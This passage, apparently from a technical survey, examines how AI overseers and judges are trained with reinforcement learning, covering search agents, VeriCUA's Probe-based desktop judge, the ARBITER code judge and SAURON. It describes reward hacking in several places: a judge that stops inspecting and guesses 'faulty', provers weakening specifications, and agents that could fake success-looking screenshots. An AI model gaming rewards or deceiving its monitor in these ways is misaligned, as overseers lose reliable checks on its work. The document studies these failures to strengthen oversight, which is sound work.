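| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, tags | **45.52** | 43.54 | 29.70 | 40.53 |

Plain outcome reward had the best average in three of the five settings. IGPO nearly matched it on the strongest model but fell to 29.70 on the base model, which had no instruction training and ended up searching only once per question. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the base model understood the search results too poorly for its belief in the right answer to be a useful signal. This explanation fits the weakness of belief rewards, but IGPO also did badly with an instruction-trained model in the Hermes format.

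The table doesn't establish a firm ranking either, because Zhao and colleagues report one training run per cell and changing the batch size can reorder the methods. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with tags, doubling the batch from 32 questions to 64 raised the score for outcome reward from 39.60 to 44.93 and lowered the score for Tree-GRPO from 41.26 to 38.25. Tree-GRPO fell from first place to last, and outcome reward took first.

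Several differences help explain why the original papers found larger gains. The tool format alone changed outcome reward's score on Qwen3-8B by 7 points, more than GiGPO's 3-point lead over it in the tag format. A new method can therefore seem better than a published one just because its format suits the model.

Ji and colleagues found that Tree-GRPO helped most with small models and few attempts. With a budget equal to two full episodes per question, it raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score from 14.9 to 31.6. With a budget of sixteen, the gain was only 3.4 points. Zhao and colleagues used models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and eight attempts per question, which leaves less room for improvement.

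GiGPO's original gains came from much longer tasks than those in the controlled test. An ALFWorld episode can last 50 steps, while most of the search agents in the test searched about twice. When an episode has only two searches, giving both the same score does little harm. The test is good evidence that plain outcome reward is hard to beat on short searches, but credit is harder to assign when an overseer makes ten or fifty inspections. Zhao and colleagues also raised the limit to 32 searches in both training and testing. Outcome reward, GiGPO and IGPO all scored about 4 to 6 points lower than with a limit of four, but few of the questions need that many searches.

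### Whether training improved the searches

Zhao and colleagues also examined the searches themselves, using Qwen3-8B in the Hermes format and 2,000 fresh questions with annotated supporting documents. At each step, they gave the untrained model the same history as the trained one and asked it to write the next query. They then compared the two queries on recall, the share of the supporting documents that the search found, and overlap, the share of the returned documents that earlier searches had already returned.

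| Method | Recall, trained | Recall, untrained | Overlap, trained | Overlap, untrained | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 37.2% | 41.7% | 4.2% | 7.9% | 2.00 |
| GiGPO | 49.6% | 40.0% | 10.5% | 7.6% | 1.67 |
| IGPO | 43.1% | 43.6% | 40.2% | 36.0% | 3.00 |
| Tree-GRPO | 39.8% | 42.6% | 26.5% | 8.7% | 2.05 |

Only GiGPO learned to write queries with better recall than the untrained model's. Outcome reward made recall worse, though its searches were less repetitive. IGPO answered the most of these questions correctly (66.1%, compared with 64.0% for outcome reward), but it searched more, and two fifths of what it retrieved was material it had already retrieved.

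The researchers attribute these habits to the rewards. GiGPO's discount makes steps near the end of an episode more valuable, which favours short episodes. IGPO rewards individual searches, and those rewards dominate when the answer is wrong, which favours further searching. The researchers didn't test these explanations by changing the discount or the search rewards. The results show that final accuracy is a poor measure of search quality, since the methods with the highest and lowest recall among the trained agents differed by only half a point in accuracy.

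### Right answers without the evidence

The most important finding for overseers is that 3,321 of Zhao and colleagues' 9,000 training questions depended on documents that the agent could not retrieve. Many search-agent experiments, including those on Tree-GRPO, use a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Zhao and colleagues checked this copy against the supporting documents listed for each question and found that 295,331 documents were missing.

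With outcome reward, the agent answered 1,697 of these questions correctly at least once in eight attempts, although one would expect it to fail on all of them and learn nothing from them. On 831, all eight attempts were right, so every advantage was zero. The other 866, almost a tenth of the training set, had both right and wrong answers, so they changed the policy. The other three methods each had between 698 and 890 questions with such mixed results.

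Zhao and colleagues think that many of these answers were guesses from the model's memory. Some may have come from other pages that mentioned the fact. Where the answers were guesses, the training signal was noise. If three of eight attempts guess correctly, each search in those three gets the advantage of +1.21 worked out earlier, although none of them found the evidence. Branching and grouping don't solve this because they also assign credit based on final scores, so a branch that guesses correctly makes its last search look useful.

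When Zhao and colleagues added the missing documents and retrained, scores on the completed collection rose for every method:

| Method | Trained with documents missing | Trained with documents added |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 43.69 | 49.49 |
| GiGPO | 44.11 | 47.23 |
| IGPO | 43.70 | 49.12 |
| Tree-GRPO | 42.57 | 44.63 |

For outcome reward and IGPO, this raised scores by more than the largest difference between any two methods in either column. The missing documents had also made the methods look more alike. When the researchers both trained and tested with the original collection, all four scored within 1.1 points of one another. Tree-GRPO was last there too, so the missing documents don't explain its gains in the original paper. The smaller models and tighter budgets are a more likely cause.

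All four methods also improved when they trained on the incomplete collection without the 3,321 unanswerable questions, even though this cut the training set by more than a third. Outcome reward rose from 43.69 to about 46.

An overseer can reach a right verdict without evidence even more easily, because it often has only two options. It may correctly reject a change just because the change is long or resembles changes that were bad in training, and every file it opened then gets credit. Developers can look for such cases by running the overseer without inspections or with their results blanked out. If it does as well as before on a set of changes, its correct verdicts on them are not evidence that it inspected the right things.

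## A judge that probes a computer before deciding whether a task was done

In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained an overseer to work on a live computer, where replaying from an earlier point is difficult. After an agent has tried to do a task, such as editing a presentation or changing a setting, the overseer examines the computer and judges whether the agent succeeded. Screenshots are often not enough, because they may not show whether the agent saved a file or what the file contains. The overseer has to choose what else to inspect and when to stop.

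### The Judge and the Probe

VeriCUA splits the work between two models. The Judge decides what to check and gives the verdict, and the Probe operates the computer. Wang and colleagues trained only the Judge.

The Judge first reads the task, the list of the agent's actions and the latest screenshots. It writes three to five checks, such as "the title of the second slide has changed", and marks each one satisfied, violated or unresolved. It rules success if every check is satisfied and failure if any is violated. Otherwise it rules "uncertain" and sends the unresolved checks to the Probe. The Probe has up to 15 steps of clicking, typing and scrolling to find evidence. It returns a new status for each check it could settle, with supporting screenshots, and the Judge rules again. The Judge can call the Probe at most twice.

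In one example, the agent had to add notes to every slide of a presentation. When GPT-5.4 was the Judge, it told the Probe to compare the slides one by one, and the Probe kept scrolling without establishing whether they all had notes. The trained Judge asked the Probe to look for a slide with no notes. One such slide proved the agent had failed, so the Judge stopped.

Suppose 3 of 12 slides lack notes. A Probe that opens slides in random order finds one without notes after opening 3.25 slides on average, whereas a full comparison opens all 12. VeriCUA's reward doesn't require a counterexample like this, unlike the reward for the code judge in the next section.

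The wording of a check also affects how long the Probe takes. To verify that the agent had disabled a feature called Presenter Console, the trained Judge named the menu that contains the setting, and the Probe found it in two steps. When the check stated only the condition, the Probe spent nine steps and never found the setting.

The Judge writes its checks only once, before any probing, and then only updates their statuses. If the Probe's first round turns up something suspicious that no check covers, the Judge can't ask the Probe to investigate it in the second round.

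### One attempt per finished machine

GRPO would have the Judge examine the same finished machine several times and compare the results, which Wang and colleagues argue isn't possible here. An agent begins each task from a saved state that the trainer can restore, but the Judge begins wherever the agent left the machine. Repeating the agent's actions may lead to a different state, and two machines with identical screenshots can still have hidden differences, such as unsaved edits. The Probe's own clicks also change the machine. The researchers therefore allow only one attempt per finished machine, which rules out branching as well as GRPO's groups.

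Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Reward Agent*, provide some evidence on how serious these problems are. They replayed 327 recorded desktop runs three times each and discarded only 6 as unstable. For the remaining 321, they ran each task's checking script after a judge had finished. The script counted 171 runs as successful after judges that only looked at screenshots, but 164, 157 and 152 after three judges that could use the machine. They attribute the differences to judges altering the machine, although imperfect replays may also have contributed.

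Newer software can copy a running machine. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes saving a desktop's running programs, including the browser's memory, and starting several branches from that point. Its tests compare screenshots and task results before and after, so they can't prove that the copies are identical. *BunshinRL* (2026) reduces the extra memory for each copy from about 1 GB to 0.5 GB. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in a different paper also called *VeriCUA*, saved the final state of an Android device so that several inspections could each start from it.

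So for self-contained machines, the limit of one attempt is probably due to cost and engineering. An overseer that inspects a live website or someone else's server would still get only one attempt.

### A price on calling the Probe

With only one attempt, there is no second one to show whether the Probe was necessary. A reward for correctness alone would give the same score to a right verdict from the screenshots and a right verdict after a long inspection. Wang and colleagues therefore made the reward depend on whether the Judge called the Probe at all:

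| Verdict | Without the Probe | With the Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Still uncertain, or unusable output | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The ground truth comes from a script that checks the machine before the Probe touches it.

Suppose the Judge would be right with probability *p* if it ruled from the screenshots, and with probability *q* if it called the Probe and then reached a verdict. Its expected rewards are

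$$\text{without the Probe: } p-0.7(1-p)=1.7p-0.7,\qquad \text{with the Probe: } 0.7q-0.3(1-q)=q-0.3.$$

Calling the Probe pays when *q* > 1.7*p* − 0.4:

| Chance of being right from the screenshots | Chance needed after probing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 45% |
| 60% | 62% |
| 70% | 79% |
| 80% | 96% |

When the Judge is more than about 82% sure of its verdict, even a perfect Probe isn't worth calling. When it is less than about 57% sure, the reward favours calling the Probe even if the call's value of information is zero, because the penalty for a wrong verdict is 0.7 without the Probe and only 0.3 with it. This fault affects a narrow range of cases, since a well-calibrated Judge choosing between two verdicts is always at least 50% sure of the one it picks. The risk of ending uncertain, which scores −1.0, also discourages pointless calls.

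A more serious weakness is that the penalty applies only to the first call. It is the same whether the Probe takes one step or thirty, and a second call adds nothing to it. Once the Judge has called the Probe, it has no incentive to limit probing, unlike the diagnostic policies, which were penalized for each measurement. The limit of two calls contains the problem here, but an overseer allowed fifty inspections would need a penalty for each one.

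The schedule also treats both kinds of mistake alike, so a Judge for code review would need different penalties.

### Comparing attempts on different machines

Wang and colleagues turned these rewards into advantages with a method that Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *REINFORCE++*. It compares each attempt with the whole training batch ℬ, in which every attempt comes from a different finished machine:

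$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu_{\mathcal{B}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\mathcal{B}}^2+\epsilon}}.$$

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the batch's rewards, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. For a batch of five, the mean is 0.34, the standard deviation is about 0.71, and the advantages are:

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, without the Probe | +1.0 | +0.93 |
| Correct, without the Probe | +1.0 | +0.93 |
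| Correct, with the Probe | +0.7 | +0.51 |
| Wrong, with the Probe | −0.3 | −0.91 |
| Wrong, without the Probe | −0.7 | −1.47 |

Every token the Judge wrote in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, so training doesn't score checks individually. In the third attempt, the decision to call the Probe gets +0.51, and so does every check, whether or not it led to useful evidence. VeriCUA therefore doesn't solve credit assignment within an attempt.

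Comparing attempts across a batch does avoid a problem with GRPO, which gets no signal from tied groups, where every attempt earns the same reward. In *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, Xu and Ding (2025) found that the share of GRPO attempts in tied groups rose from about 60% to over 80% while they trained a model on mathematics problems. Normalizing across the batch also divides every reward by the same number, so it preserves differences in stakes that GRPO can erase by dividing each group's rewards separately.

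But the batch average doesn't account for how hard each case is. Suppose half the machines are easy, and the Judge earns 1.0 on each by ruling at once. On the other half, its best option is to call the Probe, which lets it be right 70% of the time and earn 0.4 on average. The batch average is then 0.7, so even the best choice on the hard machines gets an average advantage of −0.3 before scaling. Guessing on those machines would do worse, at −0.55, so training still favours the Probe in the long run. The signal is noisier, though, because much of each advantage reflects which machine the Judge got.

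Xu and Ding measured how much this can matter. Their method also uses one attempt at a time, but it keeps a running estimate of the model's success on each problem and subtracts that estimate from the reward. When they removed the estimate and relied on batch normalization alone, results on a mathematics competition benchmark fell sharply. Developers could try the same remedy for the Judge, because the same tasks recur in training, even though each finished machine appears only once.

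Hu and colleagues recommend using a single attempt per task when several are hard to obtain. For tasks with many rounds of tool use, they recommend making several attempts and subtracting the group's average, because many failed attempts can make training unstable. VeriCUA has some features of both situations.

### What the Judge learned

Training had two stages. The Judge first learned to imitate about 1,270 records of a larger model, Kimi-K2.6, doing the same job, after Wang and colleagues had discarded those with wrong verdicts. It then practised with the reward above on 280 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. They tested it on 414 recorded OSWorld runs, 100 runs on phones from MobileWorld and 100 on websites from WebArena-Verified. The scores are the percentages of verdicts that matched the checking scripts, averaged over four trials:

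| Judge | Desktop | Phone | Web | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 81.88 | 64.00 | 58.50 | 68.13 |
| GPT-5.4, with examples | 81.40 | 66.25 | 58.50 | 68.72 |
| Kimi-K2.6, prompted | 75.85 | 74.00 | 59.00 | 69.62 |
| Kimi-K2.6, with examples | 77.05 | 70.25 | 58.50 | 68.60 |
| 4 billion parameters, prompted | 73.73 | 73.50 | 61.50 | 69.58 |
| 4 billion parameters, trained | 82.00 | 77.50 | 62.75 | 74.08 |
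| 2 billion parameters, prompted | 66.49 | 65.00 | 55.00 | 62.16 |
| 2 billion parameters, trained | 77.84 | 72.50 | 62.00 | 70.78 |
| 1 billion parameters, prompted | 52.29 | 58.75 | 40.50 | 50.51 |
| 1 billion parameters, trained | 77.11 | 75.50 | 62.25 | 71.62 |

Prompted Judges from 4 billion parameters up to GPT-5.4 all averaged between 68% and 70%. The trained 4-billion-parameter Judge reached 74.08%, and its Probe used 47.6% to 59.8% fewer tokens than when the Judge was GPT-5.4 prompted with examples. The trained 1-billion-parameter Judge also averaged higher than every prompted Judge.

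Wang and colleagues conclude that strategy matters more than scale, but the desktop results qualify this. On desktop tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 81.88% without the Judge's training, practically the same as the trained Judge's 82.00%, though the Judge used 56.9% fewer Probe tokens. GPT-5.4's average is low mainly because it did badly on phones. Scale also made a large difference among the smaller prompted models.

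Adding examples to the prompt raised GPT-5.4's average by 0.59 points and lowered Kimi-K2.6's by 1.02. Each prompt contained only two examples, which showed how to word checks and included no verdicts or evidence. These results are weak evidence about whether examples of complete inspections would help a model decide when to stop.

The trained Judge had no training on phone or web tasks, so its lead there is evidence that some of the skill transfers. On the web, however, the 4-billion-parameter Judge gained only 1.25 points from training. That is less than the standard error of each score, which with 100 runs is between about 2 and 5 points, depending on how much the four trials differ. The smallest model gained 21.75 points on the web, but it had started at 40.50%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Uncertain and unusable outputs count as wrong, so part of that gain may come from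 learning to give a verdict at all.

Imitation raised the 4-billion-parameter Judge's score on desktop tasks from 73.73% to 79.41%, and reinforcement learning then added another 2.59 points. That second gain came mainly from cases where the Judge called the Probe, which is consistent with the reward's aim of improving inspections. Wang and colleagues didn't train a version rewarded only for correctness, so it's unknown how much the penalty for using the Probe contributed.

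When the trained Judge could not call the Probe, agreement on desktop tasks fell from 82.00% to 74.09%. The first call accounted for most of that difference. Replacing the 35-billion-parameter Probe with a 4-billion-parameter one left agreement almost unchanged at 82.07%, so a small model can carry out the checks if the Judge chooses them well.

Another analysis covered 33 desktop cases in which the recorded run didn't show the decisive evidence but the Probe could still reach it. With the trained Judge, 61.9% of the Probe's actions were aimed at relevant evidence, compared with 47.6% with GPT-5.4. Aimless scrolling and waiting fell from 16.2% of actions to 5.5%.

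However, the test set favours stable cases, because Wang and colleagues kept a run only if six replays gave the same outcome and similar final screenshots. The results therefore provide little evidence about unstable machines, which were part of the team's reason for using single attempts.

### Better tools as an alternative

Access to a live machine doesn't guarantee better verdicts. VAGEN, an interactive judge that Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, averaged 63.95% in the same tests with an untrained 4-billion-parameter model, slightly below the 65.17% of the best judge that only read screenshots. When Shi and colleagues let the model Qwen3.6 explore the screen freely, it recognized far fewer successes than it did from screenshots alone. They suggest that a model may mistake its own failure to find evidence for a failure by the agent.

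Shi and colleagues improved on this without training. Their judge first lists the conditions for success, then checks them with tools that read files and settings directly. On their own set of desktop runs, accuracy with Qwen3.6 rose from 78.8% with screenshots alone to 85.0% with these checks. Sun and colleagues found that reading stored files and databases let their judge settle more Android cases without accepting more failed runs as successes.

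VeriCUA's Probe can only use the screen, so its Judge learned, in part, how to find evidence through menus. An overseer that can open any file directly may benefit less from that skill. None of these experiments trained a Judge with both kinds of access.

Sun and colleagues also let their judge abstain. On OSWorld, it gave a verdict in 78% of cases, and 88.7% of those verdicts were correct. VeriCUA's reward, by contrast, gives an uncertain verdict the lowest score. Where a person can take over the hard cases, that penalty would train the Judge to guess when it should ask for help.

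### Agents trained on the verdicts

Wang and colleagues used the finished Judge to train another agent, which got a reward of 1 when the Judge ruled success and 0 otherwise. They then counted how many tasks the agent solved at least once in four tries. Converted from their percentages, the numbers are:

| Source of the reward | All 280 tasks | 74 tasks with several applications |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 123 | 13 |
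| ZeroGUI, a judge that reads screenshots | 127 | 15 |
| Prompted Judge | 128 | 15 |
| Trained Judge | 132 | 17 |

The agent was not trained on the tasks with several applications. The trained Judge beat the prompted Judge by four tasks in the first column and two in the second. Differences this small could easily come from chance variation between training runs.

The Judge also rarely inspected anything during this training. It called the Probe for 4.28% of verdicts, compared with 5.70% for the prompted Judge. Yet it agreed with the scripts more often (81.4% compared with 77.8%) and rejected fewer successful attempts. It based more than 95% of its verdicts on the recorded run alone, so much of its advantage probably came from reading screenshots better.

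Such a low rate could become a problem if the agent adapts to it, because an agent whose reward depends mostly on screenshots has a reason to produce screenshots that look like success. Wang and colleagues report no sign of this. The trained Judge had higher agreement than the prompted one throughout training, by 4.2 points in the first half and 3.2 in the second. A longer run with a more capable agent would be a harder test.

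### Where the true outcomes come from

The best Judge still gets about a quarter of its verdicts wrong, with error rates from 18% on desktop tasks to 37% on the web. Some of these apparent errors may come from the scripts rather than the Judge. XLANG, the group behind OSWorld, has fixed more than 300 issues in that benchmark. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and found that a material share of those scores were wrong. It didn't examine runs scored as successes.

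Errors in the scripts also distort training. Suppose an agent saves a file correctly, but under a name that the script doesn't recognize. A Judge that calls the Probe, finds the file and rules success gets −0.3, while one that rules failure without looking gets +1.0.

The need for scripts also limits where this training is possible. If a task has a reliable script, developers can use it to reward the agent directly, so a trained Judge is most useful on tasks without one. Shi and colleagues used their untrained judge's verdicts to train an agent on automatically generated tasks that had no scripts. The agent solved 33.5% of OSWorld tasks, compared with 34.9% for an agent trained with OSWorld's own scripts.

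## A code judge that must produce a failing input

A reward for correct verdicts can teach an overseer to stop inspecting. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, saw this happen while training ARBITER, a judge of code written for programming competitions. The judge could run code and write its own tests. In one trial run, they rewarded it only for correctly judging whether a program was sound or faulty. Its tool calls fell from an average of 4.9 per attempt to below one, and the share of attempts with no tool calls rose from 45% to more than 70%. The training reward rose, but accuracy on a separate validation set stayed between 56% and 58%.

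The likely reason is that 85% of the training programs were faulty. A judge that always answers "faulty" gets an average reward of 0.85 without reading any code. Inspection may well have earned less at first, since the untrained model's verdicts were right only 71.41% of the time on the researchers' main benchmark. The code review example had the same problem, because running Test A lowered the overseer's accuracy from 90% to 89%.

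An equal mix of sound and faulty programs would have removed this shortcut, but a guess would still have earned 0.5 on average. A lucky guess would also have earned as much as a verdict based on evidence, as it did for the search agents that answered from memory. VeriCUA has a similar weakness, since its Judge earns the most when it reaches a correct verdict without a probe. Deng and colleagues instead moved most of the reward from the verdict to the evidence for it.

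### What the judge sees and submits

ARBITER receives a problem statement and the source code of one program. The statement defines which inputs are legal and what the program must output for them. On a competition site, official tests check whether the program gives right answers within time and memory limits. ARBITER has no access to those tests or to a correct solution. It can run Python and shell commands in a sandbox, with at most 30 tool calls and 30 minutes per program.

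It then submits three things:

- a verdict, which is either "accepted" or one of five kinds of failure (a wrong answer, too much time, too much memory, a crash, or code that doesn't compile)
- a diagnosis in ordinary language
- a counterexample generator, which is a short Python program that prints one input on which the judged program should fail

A generator is more practical than the input itself, which may be hundreds of thousands of lines long.

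The trainer can check this evidence mechanically. A validator first confirms that the input is legal. The trainer then runs the judged program and a known correct solution on that input and compares their outputs. The counterexample succeeds if the judged program gives a wrong answer, crashes or exceeds its limits.

Of the 20,000 training programs, 3,000 were correct and 850 didn't compile. Another 7,950 were near misses that scored between 76 and 99 out of 100 on the official tests. A near miss passes most tests, so an input chosen without thought will rarely make it fail.

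### Rewarding the evidence

For a faulty program, Deng and colleagues split the reward into five parts:

| What the judge gets right | Reward |
|---|---|
| The verdict that the program is faulty | 0.05 |
| A generator that runs | 0.05 |
| A legal input | 0.10 |
| An input that breaks the program | 0.75 |
| The kind of failure | 0.05 |

A correct acceptance earns 1.00, because a correct program has no failing input to submit.

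Blind guessing now earns very little. Ignoring any credit for naming the kind of failure, always answering "faulty" without a generator earns 0.85 × 0.05, or about 0.04 on average, and always answering "accepted" earns 0.15. Rejecting every program and submitting the example input from the problem statement, which is legal but rarely breaks anything, would earn about 0.16. The untrained model broke 40.61% of the faulty programs in the researchers' tests. At that rate, the 0.75 reward for breaking a program alone contributes about 0.30 per faulty program.

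The small rewards give a weak judge something to learn from before it can break any programs. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026), for example, rewards a model for writing a test that a correct program passes and a faulty one fails. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, that reward stayed near zero for long periods, so training first rewards tests just for being valid. ARBITER needed less of this help because it started from a much stronger model.

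Deng and colleagues trained ARBITER with GRPO, using 16 attempts at each program. They left out GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the 0.75 reward for breaking a program stays larger in the training signal than the 0.10 reward for a legal input.

This is still an outcome reward, so tests unrelated to the failing input get as much credit as the one that found it. But an attempt must now end with an input that breaks the program to earn most of the reward, and it is much harder to find such an input by luck than to guess correctly that the program is faulty.

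### When the judge finds no failing input

A failing input proves that a program is faulty, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is correct. In one of ARBITER's cases, a program had to track the largest sum in any square window of a grid. ARBITER compared it with a brute-force solution on 100,000 random inputs and found no mismatch. It also worked out the largest possible number of steps and timed the program at 0.088 seconds on a demanding input. ARBITER accepted the program, which also passed the official tests.

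In the second case, the program counted winning combinations in a game of hoof, paper, scissors played by cows. ARBITER tested it on 2,000 random inputs and again found no wrong answer. It then identified a loop whose running time grew with the square of the largest group of cows with the same strategy. Random inputs are very unlikely to contain a large group, so ARBITER built an input in which all 200,000 cows had the same strategy. On this input, the program needed 40 billion steps and ran out of time. The official tests had missed this fault and given the program full marks.

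The judge's tests can also share a mistake with the program. *Verification Trap* (2026) found that when a prompt falsely states that a program's input will always be sorted, the model writing the tests becomes less likely to include unsorted lists, the inputs that could have exposed the false statement. An overseer that accepts a coding agent's description of its change without checking it could miss faults in the same way.

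A machine-checked proof can support accepting code, but only for the specification it covers. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes how a model rewarded for proofs can cheat by weakening that specification, for instance by excluding difficult inputs or making the required result trivially true. Its remedy is an audit that checks for such changes and can overrule the proof checker.

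ARBITER's reward asks for no evidence at all when it accepts a program. Suppose the judge thinks the program is correct with probability *p*, and that if the program is faulty, its best input will break it with probability *h*. If the input is legal and the judge names the kind of failure correctly whenever the program breaks, rejecting earns (1 − *p*)(0.20 + 0.80*h*) on average. Accepting earns *p* − λ(1 − *p*), where λ is an optional penalty for accepting a faulty program. Accepting is therefore better when

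$$\frac{p}{1-p}>0.20+0.80h+\lambda.$$

If the judge has searched and has no input it expects to work, *h* is close to zero. Without a penalty, it should accept any program with more than a one-in-six chance of being correct, even if it strongly suspects a fault. With λ at 0.5, this threshold rises to 41%. The overseer in the code review example should accept only if the chance of a bad change is below one in six. λ would have to be 4.8 to make ARBITER that cautious.

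Deng and colleagues compared training runs with λ at 0 and 0.5 after 80 steps. On 630 programs for hard problems, their percentages convert to these counts:

| Penalty λ | Correct programs accepted (of 210) | Faulty programs accepted (of 420) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 161 | 46 |
| 0.5 | 132 | 31 |

The penalty prevented 15 wrong acceptances but also 29 right ones. The researchers don't consider either setting best for every purpose. With the losses from the code review example, 10 for accepting a bad change and 2 for rejecting a good one, the penalty reduces the total loss from 558 to 466, so it would be worth using.

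### Limiting the length of an attempt

ARBITER's reward does not penalize each test, unlike the reward that Shim and colleagues used for medical measurements, so the judge can keep working until it reaches a limit. In one run without any control on length, the median response grew from 22,600 to 29,500 tokens over 50 training steps. The share of attempts that ended without a result rose from 13.6% to 26.6%, nearly always because time ran out. The judge wrote more in each turn while the median number of turns stayed at nine, so a stricter limit on tool calls would not have solved the problem.

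Counterexample success alone could hide this problem. Over 100 steps of a run without length control, it rose only from 59.8% to 60.9%, while verdict accuracy fell from 74.8% to 57.8%. The judge wrongly accepted fewer faulty programs, which gave it more chances to find failing inputs, but it also lost more attempts to the time limit. These two changes almost cancelled out in counterexample success.

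The researchers then penalized the longest quarter of responses at every training step. Counterexample success rose at first, peaking at 62.3% when the median length had fallen from 25,900 tokens to 17,200. But the penalty kept shortening the responses, and success was down to 59.1% when the median reached 12,900 tokens. By then only 1.1% of attempts failed to finish, so there was little wasted time left to save, and the median number of turns had dropped from ten to seven. The continued penalty seems to have removed useful work.

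The final training run used the length penalty for only three periods of 20 steps, each chosen by hand when the reward stopped rising. This worked, but it gives little guidance on how to control length for another overseer. A fixed penalty has to reflect the value of an extra test or line of reasoning, which changes as the judge improves.

### How much ARBITER improved

Training raised how often the judge found a failing input for a faulty program from 40.61% to 62.67%. Verdict accuracy on a new benchmark of 900 programs rose from 71.41% to 87.41%. The benchmark uses problems from the 2026 contests of the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO), and two thirds of its programs are faulty. Always answering "faulty" would score 67%, so the untrained model did only slightly better than that.

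The counterexample results also cover programs from a second judging site. Multiplying the success rates that Deng and colleagues report for each stage of the search gives the share of faulty programs that each judge broke:

| Faulty programs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| USACO, easier problems | 79% | 97% |
| USACO, harder problems | 46% | 79% |
| Second site, failed the standard tests | 40% | 61% |
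| Second site, passed the standard tests until a user found a failing input | 33% | 50% |

The last row is closest to an overseer's job, because existing tests had missed those faults. ARBITER still couldn't break half of those programs. The gains came both from trying to break more of the faulty programs and from succeeding more often when ARBITER tried.

The judge remained weaker at recognizing correct programs. On the harder USACO problems, it accepted only 67% of the correct programs, and about one in six of the programs it accepted was faulty.

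| Judge | Could run code | Counterexample success | Output cost per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B, ARBITER's starting model | No | 16.10% | $0.0011 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Yes | 40.61% | $0.0063 |
| ARBITER | Yes | 62.67% | $0.0045 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 284 billion parameters | Yes | 57.76% | $0.0298 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 1.6 trillion parameters | No | 51.91% | $0.0740 |
| GLM-5.2, 753 billion parameters | No | 66.29% | $0.2550 |
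| Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 75.69% | $1.1316 |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 81.51% | $0.2907 |

Letting the starting model run code added about 24 percentage points, and training added another 22. ARBITER also beat a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that could only read the code. But GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 found more failing inputs than ARBITER without running code, and they would probably do even better with the same tools. ARBITER's main advantage over them is its price. GPT-5.5's output costs about 65 times as much per program, although this comparison leaves out the cost of reading the input and running the tests.

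After training, ARBITER averaged 14 to 19 turns per program, one or two more than its starting model, but wrote 22% to 33% fewer tokens. It mostly learned to run more productive tests rather than fewer.

A judge like this can also pick the best of several attempts at a problem. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) trained a model to search for inputs on which two candidate programs behave differently. When each input has only one right answer, such a difference proves that at least one program is wrong, but not which one. With 64 candidates per problem from a 30-billion-parameter model, this method picked a correct program for 73.7% of problems on one benchmark, against 66.2% for a random choice. ARBITER reached 82.6% by judging each candidate once, close to the 86.3% that a perfect judge would get. The comparison is approximate because Deng and colleagues had to generate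 new candidates for their test and didn't equalize the amount of computation.

The reward for counterexamples doesn't depend on the diagnosis, which no program can check. Three competitive programmers therefore examined 400 of ARBITER's diagnoses and found 83% correct. Among those that came with a counterexample, the input broke the program for 71.6% of the correct diagnoses and 10.3% of the others. So a working counterexample is a good sign that the diagnosis is right, and an expert could use it to decide which diagnoses to read more carefully.

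The diagnosis also helped more with repairs. When two other models revised faulty programs, ARBITER's verdict and diagnosis led to better results than its verdict and counterexample generator in 10 of 12 comparisons. At the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, this kind of feedback raised one model's expected score from 240.49 to 385.46, above the gold medal threshold of 361.12.

Most software is harder to judge in this way. The reward needs a validator, a correct solution and a way to compare outputs for every problem, and Deng and colleagues had to write all 39 validators for their benchmark. An ordinary code change has no reference solution, and its users may disagree about how it should behave. A trainer could still reward some kinds of evidence, such as an input that crashes the new version but not the old one. This reward would miss many serious faults, and an overseer trained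 on it would learn to look mainly for crashes.

### Untrained judges that must cite evidence

Developers can also demand evidence without training the judge, by accepting a verdict only if a separate check supports it. Merely giving a judge the means to gather evidence has had mixed results. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared five such judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains.

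*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes SAURON, a system that judges an agent's work on long tasks, such as updating a household budget, against a list of criteria. One model searches the final files and the record of the agent's actions. For each fact it uses, it must submit a claim and the exact location of the evidence. A separate component retrieves that source and checks the claim. It compares exact values mechanically and sends claims that need interpretation to another model, which receives only the claim and the cited passage. SAURON accepts a verdict only if the verified claims support it.

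In one example, an agent had to report spending at Amazon. The saved report gave a total of $1,147, but the account data the agent had retrieved gave $1,832.48. These two verified values were enough to show that the criterion was not met. A single value can also prove success, for instance when the criterion is that a savings goal must be $20,000. Success is therefore much easier to prove here than in ARBITER's task, where a program has to work on every legal input.

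On 2,586 human-labelled criteria, SAURON reached an F1 score of 0.96 for detecting unmet criteria and cost 23% less than Gandalf, the strongest earlier judge, which scored 0.92. A second test used records of an agent's work with planted faults. SAURON caught 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean versions. Gandalf, when given the full record of the agent's actions, caught 74% and raised false alarms on 7%.

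Access to the right evidence mattered more than checking the claims. Removing the record of the agent's actions lowered SAURON's F1 score by 0.15, while removing the claim checks lowered it by only 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%. The checks may help more against an agent that tries to mislead the judge, but Sanayei and colleagues haven't tested SAURON as a source of training rewards. All the records in their first two tests came from a single agent, Claude Opus 4.8, doing personal-assistant tasks.

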